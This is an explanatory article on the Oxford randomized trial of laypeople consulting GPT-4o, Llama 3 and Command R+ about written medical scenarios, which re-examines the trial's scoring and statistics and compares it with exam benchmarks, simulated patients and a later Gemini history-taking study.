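# The Oxford randomized trial of chatbots as medical advisers to the public

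## How the trial was set up and scored

In the late summer and autumn of 2024, a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute ran a randomized trial to find out whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. Here, "chatbot" means a large language model (LLM) that people use through a chat window. An LLM is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and replies in ordinary language. The team asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to judge written medical cases as though the illness were their own. About three quarters of them had one of three chatbots to consult, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that the chatbot users chose the right level of care no more often than the others and named a relevant illness less often.

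OpenAI's GPT-4 model could answer about 90% of US medical licensing questions correctly in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*. Developers use such exams as benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers on which they score their models. Scores like these led policymakers to speak of chatbots as a "new front door" to healthcare, a first point of contact that might take some of the load off crowded clinics. Bean and colleagues cite survey evidence that one in six American adults already consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month.

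There were also reasons for doubt, mostly from experiments on doctors. In one that the Oxford team cites, radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In another, physicians with an LLM barely outperformed physicians without one on diagnostic problems, and the LLM again did better alone. Nobody could assume that laypeople would do better. In an interview for *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025), Rebecca Payne, the general practitioner (GP) who was the trial's clinical lead, compared a medical exam to a driving theory test, since passing one does not make a person safe on the road.

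The team collected data between 21 August and 14 October 2024. Bean and colleagues released a preprint in April 2025, originally titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. *Nature Medicine* received the manuscript that May, accepted it in October and published it on 9 February 2026.

### The ten scenarios

Each participant worked from a written medical case, or vignette. The team drafted ten vignettes from the clinical summaries of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance to British doctors. They picked common conditions whose symptoms a layperson can describe without technical terms. The conditions were subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), pneumonia, gallstones, renal colic (the pain of a kidney stone), ulcerative colitis, anaemia, tinnitus, allergic rhinitis and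 the common cold. Because the texts were new, they could not have been in any model's training data.

Seven doctors took part, five GPs and two intensive care specialists, with an average of 24 years in practice. Three of them revised each scenario until they all agreed that one disposition was unambiguously best. A disposition is the choice of care, and the trial allowed five, modelled on the ways into Britain's National Health Service (NHS):

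| Disposition | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|
| Ambulance | The patient needs treatment on the way to hospital |
| Accident and emergency (A&E) | The patient needs hospital treatment |
| Urgent primary care | The patient must see a professional soon, but does not need a hospital |
| Routine GP appointment | The patient needs expert advice, without urgency |
| Self-care | The patient can manage without a professional |

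The other four doctors then read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers. They listed the diagnoses they thought plausible and, separately, the "red flag" conditions, which are serious ones a doctor would want to rule out. The team pooled these into a list of relevant conditions for each scenario. In all ten cases the list included the intended condition, which is decent evidence that the texts were clear.

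One case given to participants describes a 20-year-old electrical engineering student who suddenly developed a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends on a Friday night. He has no long-term illnesses. It hurts to look down, which is an important sign. The text also mentions that he drinks regularly, shares a flat with six friends and has just finished some stressful exams, details that VentureBeat rightly calls red herrings. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage and should go to an emergency department immediately.

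Every scenario had sections on the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. These deliberately included more detail than needed, so that participants had to work out what mattered. A clinician would find the important facts by history-taking, asking questions that draw out what a patient does not think to mention. In the trial, participants decided what to type, and it was up to the chatbot to ask for any important facts they left out.

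### The participants and the three chatbots

The team recruited participants through Prolific, an online research panel that also helped fund the project. Participants had to be over 18 and speak English, and each received £2.25. Sampling by demographic group made each arm of the trial similar in make-up to the UK adult population. The team randomly assigned 340 people to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3, 314 to Command R+ and 301 to a control group, which received no chatbot from the researchers. Each person completed up to two randomly drawn scenarios, and collection continued until each group had supplied 600 responses. This gave 2,400 responses in total, with roughly 60 for each scenario in each group.

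Bean and colleagues chose each model for a different reason. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest user base, so it was the one the public would most likely consult. Meta's Llama 3 has open weights, so anyone can download and adapt it, and developers of specialized medical chatbots would probably build on a model of that sort. Cohere's Command R+ searches the internet before it replies, which might make its answers more reliable. Participants did not know which model they had. They reached it through a plain research interface, so the trial tested the underlying models and not the companies' own apps. Participants had to send at least one message per scenario and could send as many more as they liked.

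Participants could see two questions throughout. One, "What healthcare service do you need?", was multiple choice. The other asked them to explain their choice in their own words and to "name all specific medical conditions you consider relevant to your decision", with "suspected broken bone" as an example of how specific to be.

The obvious objection to the design is that none of the participants was ill. Bean and colleagues chose role-play to limit the risk to participants and to give every group comparable cases. They concede that it leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms, and they propose more realistic tests once chatbots succeed on written ones. It is hard to say whether role-play made the chatbots look better or worse. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina, told VentureBeat that a person in blinding pain would not write good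 prompts. On that view, role-play made the chatbots look better, since participants were calm and had a doctor's description in front of them. But a sick person can also answer follow-up questions that the scenario didn't cover, and has far more reason to keep asking until the advice makes sense than a participant paid £2.25.

The trial was fairly realistic by the standards of the field. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found four studies of how well LLMs judge the urgency of a case, and patients didn't enter their own symptoms in any of them. As a middle option, researchers for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* gave people ChatGPT or a symptom-checking app together with one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Such descriptions keep the vagueness of a patient's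 own account, which doctors tend to remove, but the participants are still playing the part of a patient.

### What the control group was free to do

The researchers told the control group to use any source they would ordinarily use at home. In the survey afterwards, most reported using a search engine or going straight to a website they trusted, most often the NHS site. This is a sensible comparison for a health service deciding whether to send people to a chatbot, because the real-life alternative is a search engine. But no group had to manage without any help, so the trial cannot show whether using a chatbot is better than unaided judgement. A finding of "no better than the control group" means no better than people who could look things up, many of them on a well-edited public website that other countries may lack.

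The control group also had the advantage of choosing tools they already knew, while the chatbot users had to work with whatever the researchers assigned them. Controls knew that they had no chatbot, which there was no practical way to hide. Survey answers indicate that most participants followed their instructions, since controls relied much more on search and much less on LLMs than the other groups did. Because some did not, Bean and colleagues read the comparison as the effect of telling people to use an LLM, which differs slightly from the effect of using one. AI summaries at the top of search results were still in limited use in the autumn of 2024, but a control group recruited today would find it much harder to search without reading a chatbot's answer.

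### Scoring the answers

A disposition counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly. The team separately reported how often people judged a case too serious or not serious enough, because the consequences differ. Undertriage, which means choosing or advising less urgent care than the case needs, can be fatal.

Each case had a single correct level of care, which three doctors agreed on unanimously after rewriting the texts together. This is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, and the other four doctors only listed conditions and did not choose a level of care. Adjacent levels can also be close in practice. Someone who called an ambulance for a case marked A&E would arrive at the same hospital, yet would score no better than someone who stayed at home. Other studies have been more lenient. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage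 failure* (2026), a test of consumer health chatbots, counted an answer as wrong only if it fell outside a range of acceptable levels, and just four of its 60 cases carried an unambiguous emergency label. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 American adults sorted 45 cases into only three levels and got 60.9% right. Guessing would get 33% right with three levels and 20% with the Oxford trial's five, so the same skill produces a lower score on the five-level scale.

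The strict scoring affects absolute results, such as how many people chose wrongly, more than the comparison between groups, because everyone was scored with the same answer key. However, scoring answers only as right or wrong may hide a modest difference between the groups.

The rule for scoring conditions was generous. An answer was correct if at least one of the illnesses a participant named appeared on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. A participant can easily be right on one of the two scores and wrong on the other. In the article's illustration of the headache case, a participant tells the chatbot that his head really hurts, learns that it might be meningitis and opts for urgent primary care. His answer for the condition is correct because meningitis is on the list, but urgent primary care is the wrong choice.

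Software matched the answers to the listed conditions, accepting any entry that differed from a condition by no more than 20% of its characters, which allows for most misspellings. The team had marked 200 answers by hand to find the best threshold, and at 20% the software wrongly accepted two answers and wrongly rejected two. This error rate is low but slightly understated, because the team used the same 200 answers to set the threshold and to check it.

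Counting an answer as correct if it includes any relevant condition, regardless of how many wrong ones it also includes, favours long lists. Bean and colleagues reply that participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so in practice the rule came close to requiring one correct answer. That is a reasonable reply for the human participants, but it does not settle the comparison with the models alone, which received the full scenario and the questions directly, with no human user. The models were also asked to name all relevant conditions, and the article does not report how many they named. In conversation with participants, the chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions on average. If the models alone typically named five or six, some of their lead over people came from longer lists rather than better judgement. The chatbot users and the control group are easier to compare because both were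 people answering the same question in a few words.

### Departures from the registered plan

The team preregistered the human experiment, publishing the design and planned analysis in advance so that readers could check whether either changed after the researchers saw the data. Bean and colleagues disclose several changes. A technical fault left some participants in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups without any reply from the model, and the team paid and replaced 98 of them. It replaced another 13 because a software error at Prolific had put them in more than one group. The team had originally planned for exactly 300 people per group, with two scenarios each. After the faults, it switched to collecting 600 responses per group, with no more than two from any one person, so the groups differ in the number of people.

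These look like repairs, and nothing suggests an attempt to steer the result. Replacing people whose chatbot never answered probably helped the chatbots, if it had any effect. At least one blank reply remained. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) reprints a conversation in which one reply is empty and the participant carries on. The team also excluded 493 people who began the study but didn't finish it. Of these, 392 never got past the opening survey. The other 101 dropped out at similar rates across the groups, between 20 and 30 from each.

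The significance tests treat the 600 responses as separate observations, although most participants gave two. Even if each person's two answers were always both right or both wrong, the margins of error would grow by at most about 40%. That is too little to erase a large difference between groups, but it could matter for a borderline one.

After preregistration, the researchers added tests of the models alone to help explain the participants' results. They gave each model every scenario 60 times and asked the two questions in separate prompts, because the models followed the multiple-choice format less reliably when asked both at once. Of the changes to the plan, this one most affects how to read the paper, because it makes the comparison between people and models, which most of the headlines were about, exploratory. The comparison between chatbot users and the control group was preregistered.

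Anyone can recheck the scoring. The team has published its code, the scenario texts and the 1,800 chatbot conversations, a collection known as HELP-Med.

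## What users, chatbots alone, exam questions and simulated patients scored

The three models named a relevant illness almost every time when given the scenarios directly, but people who consulted them did so about a third of the time. The gap was narrower for the choice of care, largely because the models were often wrong there too. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Each row for a single model or group is based on 600 answers, while the simulated patients (LLMs told to play the patient) gave 300.

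| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using GPT-4o | at most 34.5% | about 43.7% |
| People using Llama 3 | at most 34.5% | 44.2% |
| People using Command R+ | at most 34.5% | about 41.7% |
| All chatbot users | about 33.5% | about 43.2% |
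| Control group | 47.0% | about 42.3% |
| Simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |

Bean and colleagues print the scores of the models alone but only plot those of each group of people, so the entries marked "about" are calculated from other numbers in the article. For disposition, the article gives the overall rate (43.0%), the best chatbot group's rate (44.2%) and a test statistic comparing each chatbot group with the control group. If those tests used the usual continuity correction, one set of whole numbers fits them all: 262 correct answers out of 600 with GPT-4o, 265 with Llama 3, 250 with Command R+ and 254 in the control group. The control group's 47.0% for conditions comes from the preprint, which VentureBeat quotes, and The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* gives the same figure. The chatbot users' 33.5% follows from the published odds ratio, as shown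 below. Since no chatbot group exceeded 34.5%, none can have scored much below 31%, so the choice of model hardly mattered for this question.

In the abstract, Bean and colleagues describe the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both measures, which is true but combines two different results. On conditions, the users of each model did worse than the control group, by gaps that chance alone would produce in fewer than one in a thousand trials. They also named fewer relevant conditions per answer, between 0.34 and 0.54 depending on the model, against 0.55 to 0.67 for the control group. On disposition, there was no measurable difference. Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two results in *AI in primary care*, a commentary for GPs. On their project page, however, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off not using chatbots", which the trial supports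 for naming an illness but not for deciding where to go.

If every participant had copied the disposition their model chose after reading the full scenario, 44% of the choices would still have been wrong. Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions but the worst at choosing a disposition. It scored 48.8% on disposition against 44.2% for its users, a gap small enough to be chance. GPT-4o outscored its users by 21 points and Command R+ by about 14, both well beyond chance. These scores come from asking each model about the same ten cases 60 times, so they are better evidence of how the models do on these cases than of how they would do on others.

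All four groups of people tended to underestimate how urgent their cases were, though GPT-4o users did so slightly less than the control group. If one answer were picked at random from each of these two groups, the GPT-4o user's would be the more urgent 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. The P value was 0.023, but the difference would not be statistically significant after the usual adjustment for making three such comparisons. The figure was 52.9% for Llama 3 and 51.4% for Command R+. These results weakly suggest that two of the chatbots moved people towards safer answers, and there is little sign that cautious chatbots would send many healthy people to hospital.

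Participants also rated their confidence, which was somewhat higher when their answer was right. Controls were more confident than Command R+ users and about as confident as the other two groups. GPT-4o users were more willing than controls to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming the illness, so a satisfaction survey would have given a misleading picture of GPT-4o.

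### How much worse chatbot users did on conditions

Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of all chatbot users combined. VentureBeat reported this as "76% more likely", a common confusion of odds with probability that makes a large difference here.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the control group, 47% of answers were right and 53% were wrong, so the odds of a right answer were 47/53, or 0.89. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so a ratio of 1.76 implies that the chatbot users' odds were 0.89/1.76, or about 0.50. That corresponds to 33.5% right answers.

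"More likely" normally refers to probabilities, and 47 divided by 33.5 is 1.40, so the control group was about 40% more likely to name a relevant condition. For "76% more likely" to be true, chatbot users would have had to score 27%, which is lower than any of the three groups can have scored. A ratio of odds is close to a ratio of probabilities when an event is rare, so confusing them makes little difference in studies of uncommon diseases. The difference grows as the event becomes more common.

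A gap of 13.5 percentage points is still big. The control group named a relevant illness in 13 or 14 more of every 100 answers than chatbot users did. The published 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.45 to 2.13. With the control group's rate fixed at 47%, that means controls were between about 24% and 60% more likely to name a relevant illness.

This interval doesn't account for most people answering twice. Correcting for that would, at worst, put the margin of error on the 13.5-point gap at between six and seven points, so the interval would still exclude zero.

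Bean and colleagues also write that controls were 1.57 times "more likely" to identify one of the red flag conditions, but the article does not give the underlying percentages. If 1.57 is also an odds ratio, the difference in likelihood is again smaller than it sounds.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

On disposition, the chatbot groups scored within two points of the control group, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This does not establish that chatbots make no difference to where people seek care, because the trial may have been too small to detect an effect.

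How small a difference could this trial see? With about 43% of answers correct and 600 answers in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is the square root of 0.43 × 0.57 × 2/600, which comes to 2.9 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 5.6 points. Applying it to each comparison gives these ranges for the effect of being told to use the chatbot:

| Chatbot | Difference from control | 95% range |
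|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.3 points | −4.3 to +6.9 |
| Llama 3 | +1.8 points | −3.8 to +7.4 |
| Command R+ | −0.7 points | −6.3 to +4.9 |

Pooling all three chatbots narrows the range a little, to between roughly −4 and +5 points, so the data are compatible with no effect, a modest benefit or a modest harm. A benefit of five or six points would mean one more person in every 17 to 20 going to the right place. A health service would not consider that negligible, though whether it is worth having depends on what it costs.

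The repeated answers matter more here than they did for conditions. In the worst case, they would widen the 5.6-point margin to almost eight points. The true margin is probably much closer to 5.6, because each person judged two different cases, and being right about a headache only partly predicts being right about hay fever.

To show that chatbots and ordinary sources are equally good, researchers would have to name in advance the smallest difference they care about, then collect enough answers to rule it out. Ruling out a three-point difference would take about 2,100 answers per group, three and a half times as many as the Oxford team had. The trial does rule out a large benefit to users. GPT-4o alone scored 22 points higher than the control group on disposition, but the people using it gained nothing close to that.

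### Exam questions as a substitute

Collecting the human answers took almost eight weeks. Developers mostly rely on quicker tests, and the team tried two of them on the same ten cases to see whether either would have predicted the users' poor results.

MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The team searched it for questions that mentioned any condition on the doctors' lists and found 236, including 40 each for pneumonia and anaemia but only ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage and six for tinnitus. They gave each model five worked examples before the questions. The models mostly reached the pass mark for human candidates, which is about 60%.

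Bean and colleagues then compared each model's exam score on a topic with the score of the people who had used that model for the matching scenario. Across the 30 pairs (three models and ten scenarios), the exam score was higher than the users' score for conditions in all 30 and for disposition in 26. Of the four exceptions, three involved Command R+ and one Llama 3. In several pairs the model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

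So a good exam score overstates how well people will do with a chatbot. This is not very surprising, because the tasks are different. The exam gives a few answers to choose from, and a question that mentions pneumonia may well be about which antibiotic to prescribe. MedQA is also public, so models may have been trained on its questions.

A benchmark that overstates how well users will do on every topic could still be useful if models scored higher on the topics where their users did better. Bean and colleagues found the two sets of scores "largely uncorrelated", but printed no coefficient. Both sets are noisy enough that a real correlation would have been hard to detect. On tinnitus, a single exam question changes a model's score by 17 points. Each of the users' scores is based on about 60 answers, which gives it a margin of error of 12 or 13 points either way.

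The exams have since become even less useful for comparing models. *Benchmark bickering*, by Kucharski, recounts that the medical AI company OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam in 2025. When a later comparison ranked general-purpose models above its product on popular benchmarks, the company objected that those models had already seen the questions and answers.

### Simulated patients as a substitute

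The other quick test replaces the human user with a simulated patient. The team told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and the two questions, and had it consult one of the three models. They also told it to put the scenario into lay language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. The two programs exchanged messages until the simulated patient answered the questions. The team ran ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, 300 in total. They used GPT-4o as the patient every time so that all three models had the same simulated patient.

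These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right disposition in 57.3%. For real users, the figures were about 33.5% and 43.2%. A developer who had tested only with simulated patients would have expected real users to do clearly better than the control group on both questions.

The simulated patients also varied much less than real people given the same scenario and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right disposition in all ten runs or in none. The ten runs used the same program and instructions, so they were closer to asking one patient ten times than to asking ten patients.

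Bean and colleagues give the 57.3% a margin of 5.6 points, which would be correct if the 300 conversations were independent. If the ten runs of a combination nearly always agree, there are effectively about 30 observations, and the margin for a fresh set of cases would be closer to 18 points. Even 18 points understates the uncertainty, because the three models shared the same ten scenarios. The 27-point overstatement on conditions is large enough to remain despite this uncertainty. The 14-point overstatement on disposition is real for these ten scenarios but might not appear with ten others.

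To test whether simulated patients at least predict which scenarios will go badly, the team fitted a straight line for each model, relating simulated patients' scores to real users' scores across the scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored ten points higher in one scenario than in another, real users also scored ten points higher on average. A slope of 0 would mean that the simulated scores did not help predict the real ones.

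| Model consulted | Slope for disposition | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Bean and colleagues find no relationship for conditions, which fits the estimates at or just below zero. They call the disposition scores "only weakly predictive", which seems too harsh. Because the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means that real GPT-4o users did about 33 points better in the scenarios that simulated patients always got right than in those they always got wrong. A test that could reliably separate cases with, say, a 25% success rate from cases with a 58% success rate would be quite valuable.

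The word "reliably" is the problem, because each line is fitted to only ten points, one per scenario. If the margins are 95% intervals, as they are elsewhere in the article, the 33 points could be anything from 8 to 58. For Command R+, the simulation might be moderately informative about disposition, useless or slightly misleading, and the data are too limited to show which. Its slope on conditions is also uncertain and could be as high as 0.5. With ten points, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a simulation of middling quality would usually fail this test.

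On its project page, the group writes of the exams and simulations that "None of them could predict human-LLM interaction failures," which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. There is good evidence that both substitutes overestimate how well users do, especially on conditions. The evidence that they cannot tell worse cases from better ones is weak, and for simulated patients and disposition it slightly suggests that they can. Someone choosing between ten draft versions of a chatbot would care mostly about whether the substitutes can tell worse from better, and would need a study with many more scenarios to find out.

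Later work, mostly on customer service, supports a general distrust of simulated users. The benchmark *τ*-bench tests how AI agents handle requests such as returning a purchase, normally with an LLM playing the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares how 451 real people and 31 simulators behaved on the benchmark's 165 tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models did not necessarily imitate people more faithfully.

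Simulated users can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do the benchmark's retail tasks. Simulated users made the agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse than they were on hard ones. Changing the LLM that played the customer shifted an agent's success rate by up to nine points, so the Oxford simulation's results may also depend on its use of GPT-4o alone. The simulated users also represented speakers of Indian English and African American English less accurately than other speakers.

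*The Average Patient* (2026) also found a lack of variety among simulated patients. It compared psychiatric patients played by 17 models with real people who had the same total score on a symptom questionnaire, and the simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas real people have some symptoms badly and others not at all. Giving the models a real person's symptom profile reduced the problem. The Oxford team's simulated patients had a detailed scenario but no information about the person reading it, such as how much they would bother to type or which details they would think worth mentioning.

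## Where the help was lost between chatbot and user

When GPT-4o received a whole scenario, it named a relevant condition in 94.7% of its answers. In conversations with participants about the same scenarios, it mentioned one only 65.7% of the time. About a third of all participants who used GPT-4o named one in their final answer. The rate therefore fell by roughly 29 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by about 32 more between the conversation and the final answer.

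Bean and colleagues found the same pattern with the other two models. Llama 3 mentioned a relevant condition in 67.0% of conversations and Command R+ in 73.2%, well below their scores when they worked without a user. The conversation figures have margins of error of about six percentage points.

Users' failure to report conditions the chatbots had suggested is enough to explain why they did worse than the control group. Since wrong guesses carried no penalty, participants who listed every condition their chatbot mentioned would have scored between 66% and 73%, compared with the control group's 47%. But when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, its user named one at most about half the time.

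These figures probably overstate both losses somewhat. When tested alone, the models had instructions to name all relevant conditions, whereas a user might only have asked how to ease the pain. A chatbot could therefore have had enough information for a diagnosis without offering one. The team also told GPT-4o to extract any conditions listed in the chatbots' replies. This presumably included illnesses that a chatbot had called unlikely, and a user who left those out was not ignoring good advice.

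Bean and colleagues tracked only the medical conditions in this way. They do not report how often the chatbots recommended the right level of care in conversation, so there is no similar account of why users chose the wrong one.

### What users told the chatbots

The team read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. For each, they recorded whether the user's first message contained enough information to identify the condition, and whether the conversation as a whole did. They also noted how accurate the chatbot's suggestions were and whether the user followed them.

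In 16 of the 30 conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked.

In one conversation about the gallstones scenario, the participant never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Gallstones typically cause attacks of severe pain in the upper right of the abdomen, so all three details would have helped. A doctor would ask about them almost immediately. The participant had these details on the screen but may not have realized they mattered.

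Several other users mostly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invites a reply about stress and little else. One seems to have deliberately held back some symptoms to check the chatbot's suggestions against them later. That is a reasonable way to test an adviser, but it gives the adviser less information.

Thirty conversations are enough to illustrate what goes wrong but too few to measure how much each problem contributed. Users gave incomplete descriptions in 16 of the 30, or 53%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 70%, and the team saw most of the other problems only once or twice. Bean and colleagues do not report how many of the incomplete descriptions led to a wrong suggestion. There is also no evidence that missing information explains all of the early loss. The nine users who never added anything make up 30% of the sample, close to the roughly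 31% of all 1,800 conversations in which the chatbots failed to mention a relevant condition, but nothing shows that these were the same conversations.

### What the chatbots did with it

Some of the chatbots' poor replies had little to do with missing information. In two conversations, the chatbot started with correct suggestions and added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, it expanded on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" (a complication of pregnancy) in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In another conversation, a chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number (the UK's is 999).

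Users sometimes correct a chatbot's mistakes. In a conversation about renal colic, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user corrected it and reached the right conclusion. People without medical training can do this, at least when the reply plainly doesn't fit what they told the chatbot, but a plausible wrong diagnosis is much harder to spot.

### What users did with the suggestions

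The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct.

If users had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random, that figure would have stayed at about 34%. They did less than five points better than that, so they barely filtered the suggestions. The improvement is probably real, since the 95% intervals do not overlap (32.3% to 35.9% for the chatbots and 36.3% to 41.4% for the users).

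A person who could reliably tell the right diagnosis from two wrong ones would hardly need the chatbot, so it would be unfair to blame users for carelessness. Two participants seem to have judged the advice as they would a human adviser's, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Bean and colleagues argue that better communication from the model to the user would make a large difference, because the models alone outperform most users. A chatbot could, for instance, rank its suggestions and explain which symptoms count for or against each one, though the trial did not test whether that would help.

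### The two headache conversations

In the best-known example from the transcripts, two people consulted GPT-4o about the student with a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reprints what they wrote. One described "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids and over-the-counter painkillers. The other wrote "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever", repeated that it had come on suddenly, and also mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised this user to go to the emergency room.

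Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of inconsistency, in which "very similar messages" received opposite advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* likewise used the pair to show how much small changes in wording matter, and The Express Tribune (2026) reported that both people described the same symptoms.

Only one of the users mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, as Bean and colleagues point out in the caption to the transcripts. That detail is one of the most useful for telling a bleed from a migraine. Doctors treat a very severe headache that strikes within moments as a possible bleed until tests rule it out, whereas a migraine usually builds up more slowly.

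In *Medical chatbots*, Lumley (2026), a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, reads the case as a failure of history-taking. Doctors have to learn what to ask people who don't know what is important, and he sees no reason in principle why a chatbot could not learn it too. On this view, GPT-4o should have asked how the headache began before suggesting a cause, though Lumley accepts that it may seem unfair to blame a chatbot for not knowing something the user left out.

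The two readings require different remedies. If the problem is inconsistency, developers should train models to give the same advice however a user phrases the same facts. That would not have helped the person with the "terrible" headache, because a consistent model that never asked about onset would tell everyone who sent that message to lie down. If the problem is history-taking, the model has to ask more questions. Bean and colleagues call for both remedies.

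Neither remedy fully addresses the problem, because the advice to rest was wrong even given the information GPT-4o had. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, which is also an emergency, so GPT-4o could have told this user to go to hospital without asking anything further. A third remedy would be to make chatbots treat certain combinations of symptoms as emergencies by default, though this would cause more false alarms.

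A single pair of conversations is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same message differently, so the mention of sudden onset may not have caused the difference. Sending GPT-4o each message many times, with and without the mention of sudden onset, would help settle the question.

### A larger test of history-taking

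Google researchers have since tested whether a chatbot that interviews its user does better. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users in the United States to five versions of a chatbot. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and differed only in their instructions. The study ran from June 2025 to April 2026, and participants described their own symptoms rather than those in a scenario.

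Participants could report any diagnosis from a health professional, at the time or two weeks later, and 1,228 gave a usable one. A chatbot's list of possible diagnoses counted as accurate if the professional's diagnosis was among the first five.

| Version | How it ran the conversation | Accuracy of the list |
|---|---|---|
| User-led | Replied as Gemini normally would | About 46% or 58%, depending on the reading explained below |
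| Fixed questions | Asked a set list of standard medical-history questions | 75.6%, combined with flexible questions |
| Flexible questions | Covered the same topics but could skip irrelevant ones | 75.6%, combined with fixed questions |
| Free interview, running list | Chose its own questions and updated its list at every turn | 71.4%, combined with list at the end |
| Free interview, list at the end | Chose its own questions and gave its list only at the end | 71.4%, combined with running list |

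Breda and colleagues report that the four interviewing versions were on average 27.34% more accurate than the user-led one, whose score they show only in a chart. The user-led version scored about 46% if they mean percentage points, or about 58% if they mean a relative increase. Gemini did about as well when it chose its own questions as when it asked the standard ones, with a difference small enough to be due to chance.

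The standard questions covered where the symptoms were, how severe they were, how often they came and when they started. The gallstones user left out the first three, and the user with the "terrible" headache did not say when it started.

Asking users questions does not always draw out enough information, however. In one conversation that clinicians rated as poor, the user typed only "Fatigue". The chatbot replied with a long list of questions, and the user answered "Headache". The user had reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder, but the conversation never produced enough information to support that diagnosis. The interviewing versions had instructions to ask at most two questions at a time, which may have made the questions easier to answer.

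There is also some evidence that information mattered more than the model's capability. When Breda and colleagues gave the finished transcripts to newer and larger Gemini models, the lists improved only slightly. The comparison did not test whether those models would have conducted better interviews.

Part of the advantage may have come from the length of the lists rather than the interviews. The interviewing versions had instructions to give five diagnoses, and the user-led version had instructions to give a list of any length. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis. For a separate comparison, Breda and colleagues generated five diagnoses from each user-led conversation that lacked a list, and they acknowledge that this makes the user-led version look better than it was.

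The gap may be smaller than it first appears, judging by another of their figures. Across all 1,228 participants, including those with the user-led version, the reported diagnosis was among the first five 72.6% of the time, about as often as with the interviewing versions alone. That overall rate is hard to reconcile with a large gap unless few participants had the user-led version, the added lists closed much of the gap, or the scoring differed.

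The study has other limits. Fewer than 9% of participants supplied a diagnosis, and some of them may have misunderstood or misremembered it. Others had lived with a chronic illness for years and knew which symptoms to mention. The study also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether even the best version is more useful than an ordinary web search.

The most important limit of the study by Breda and colleagues is that it measured the chatbot's list, not the user's decision. The reported diagnosis came first on the list only 43.2% of the time, so many users would still have had to pick the right one out of five. The Oxford participants did barely better than chance when choosing from about two. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford result largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from laypeople, but about half of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant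 condition. Better interviews might prevent much of the loss before that point, but they would prevent the later loss only if they also produced shorter or clearer advice.

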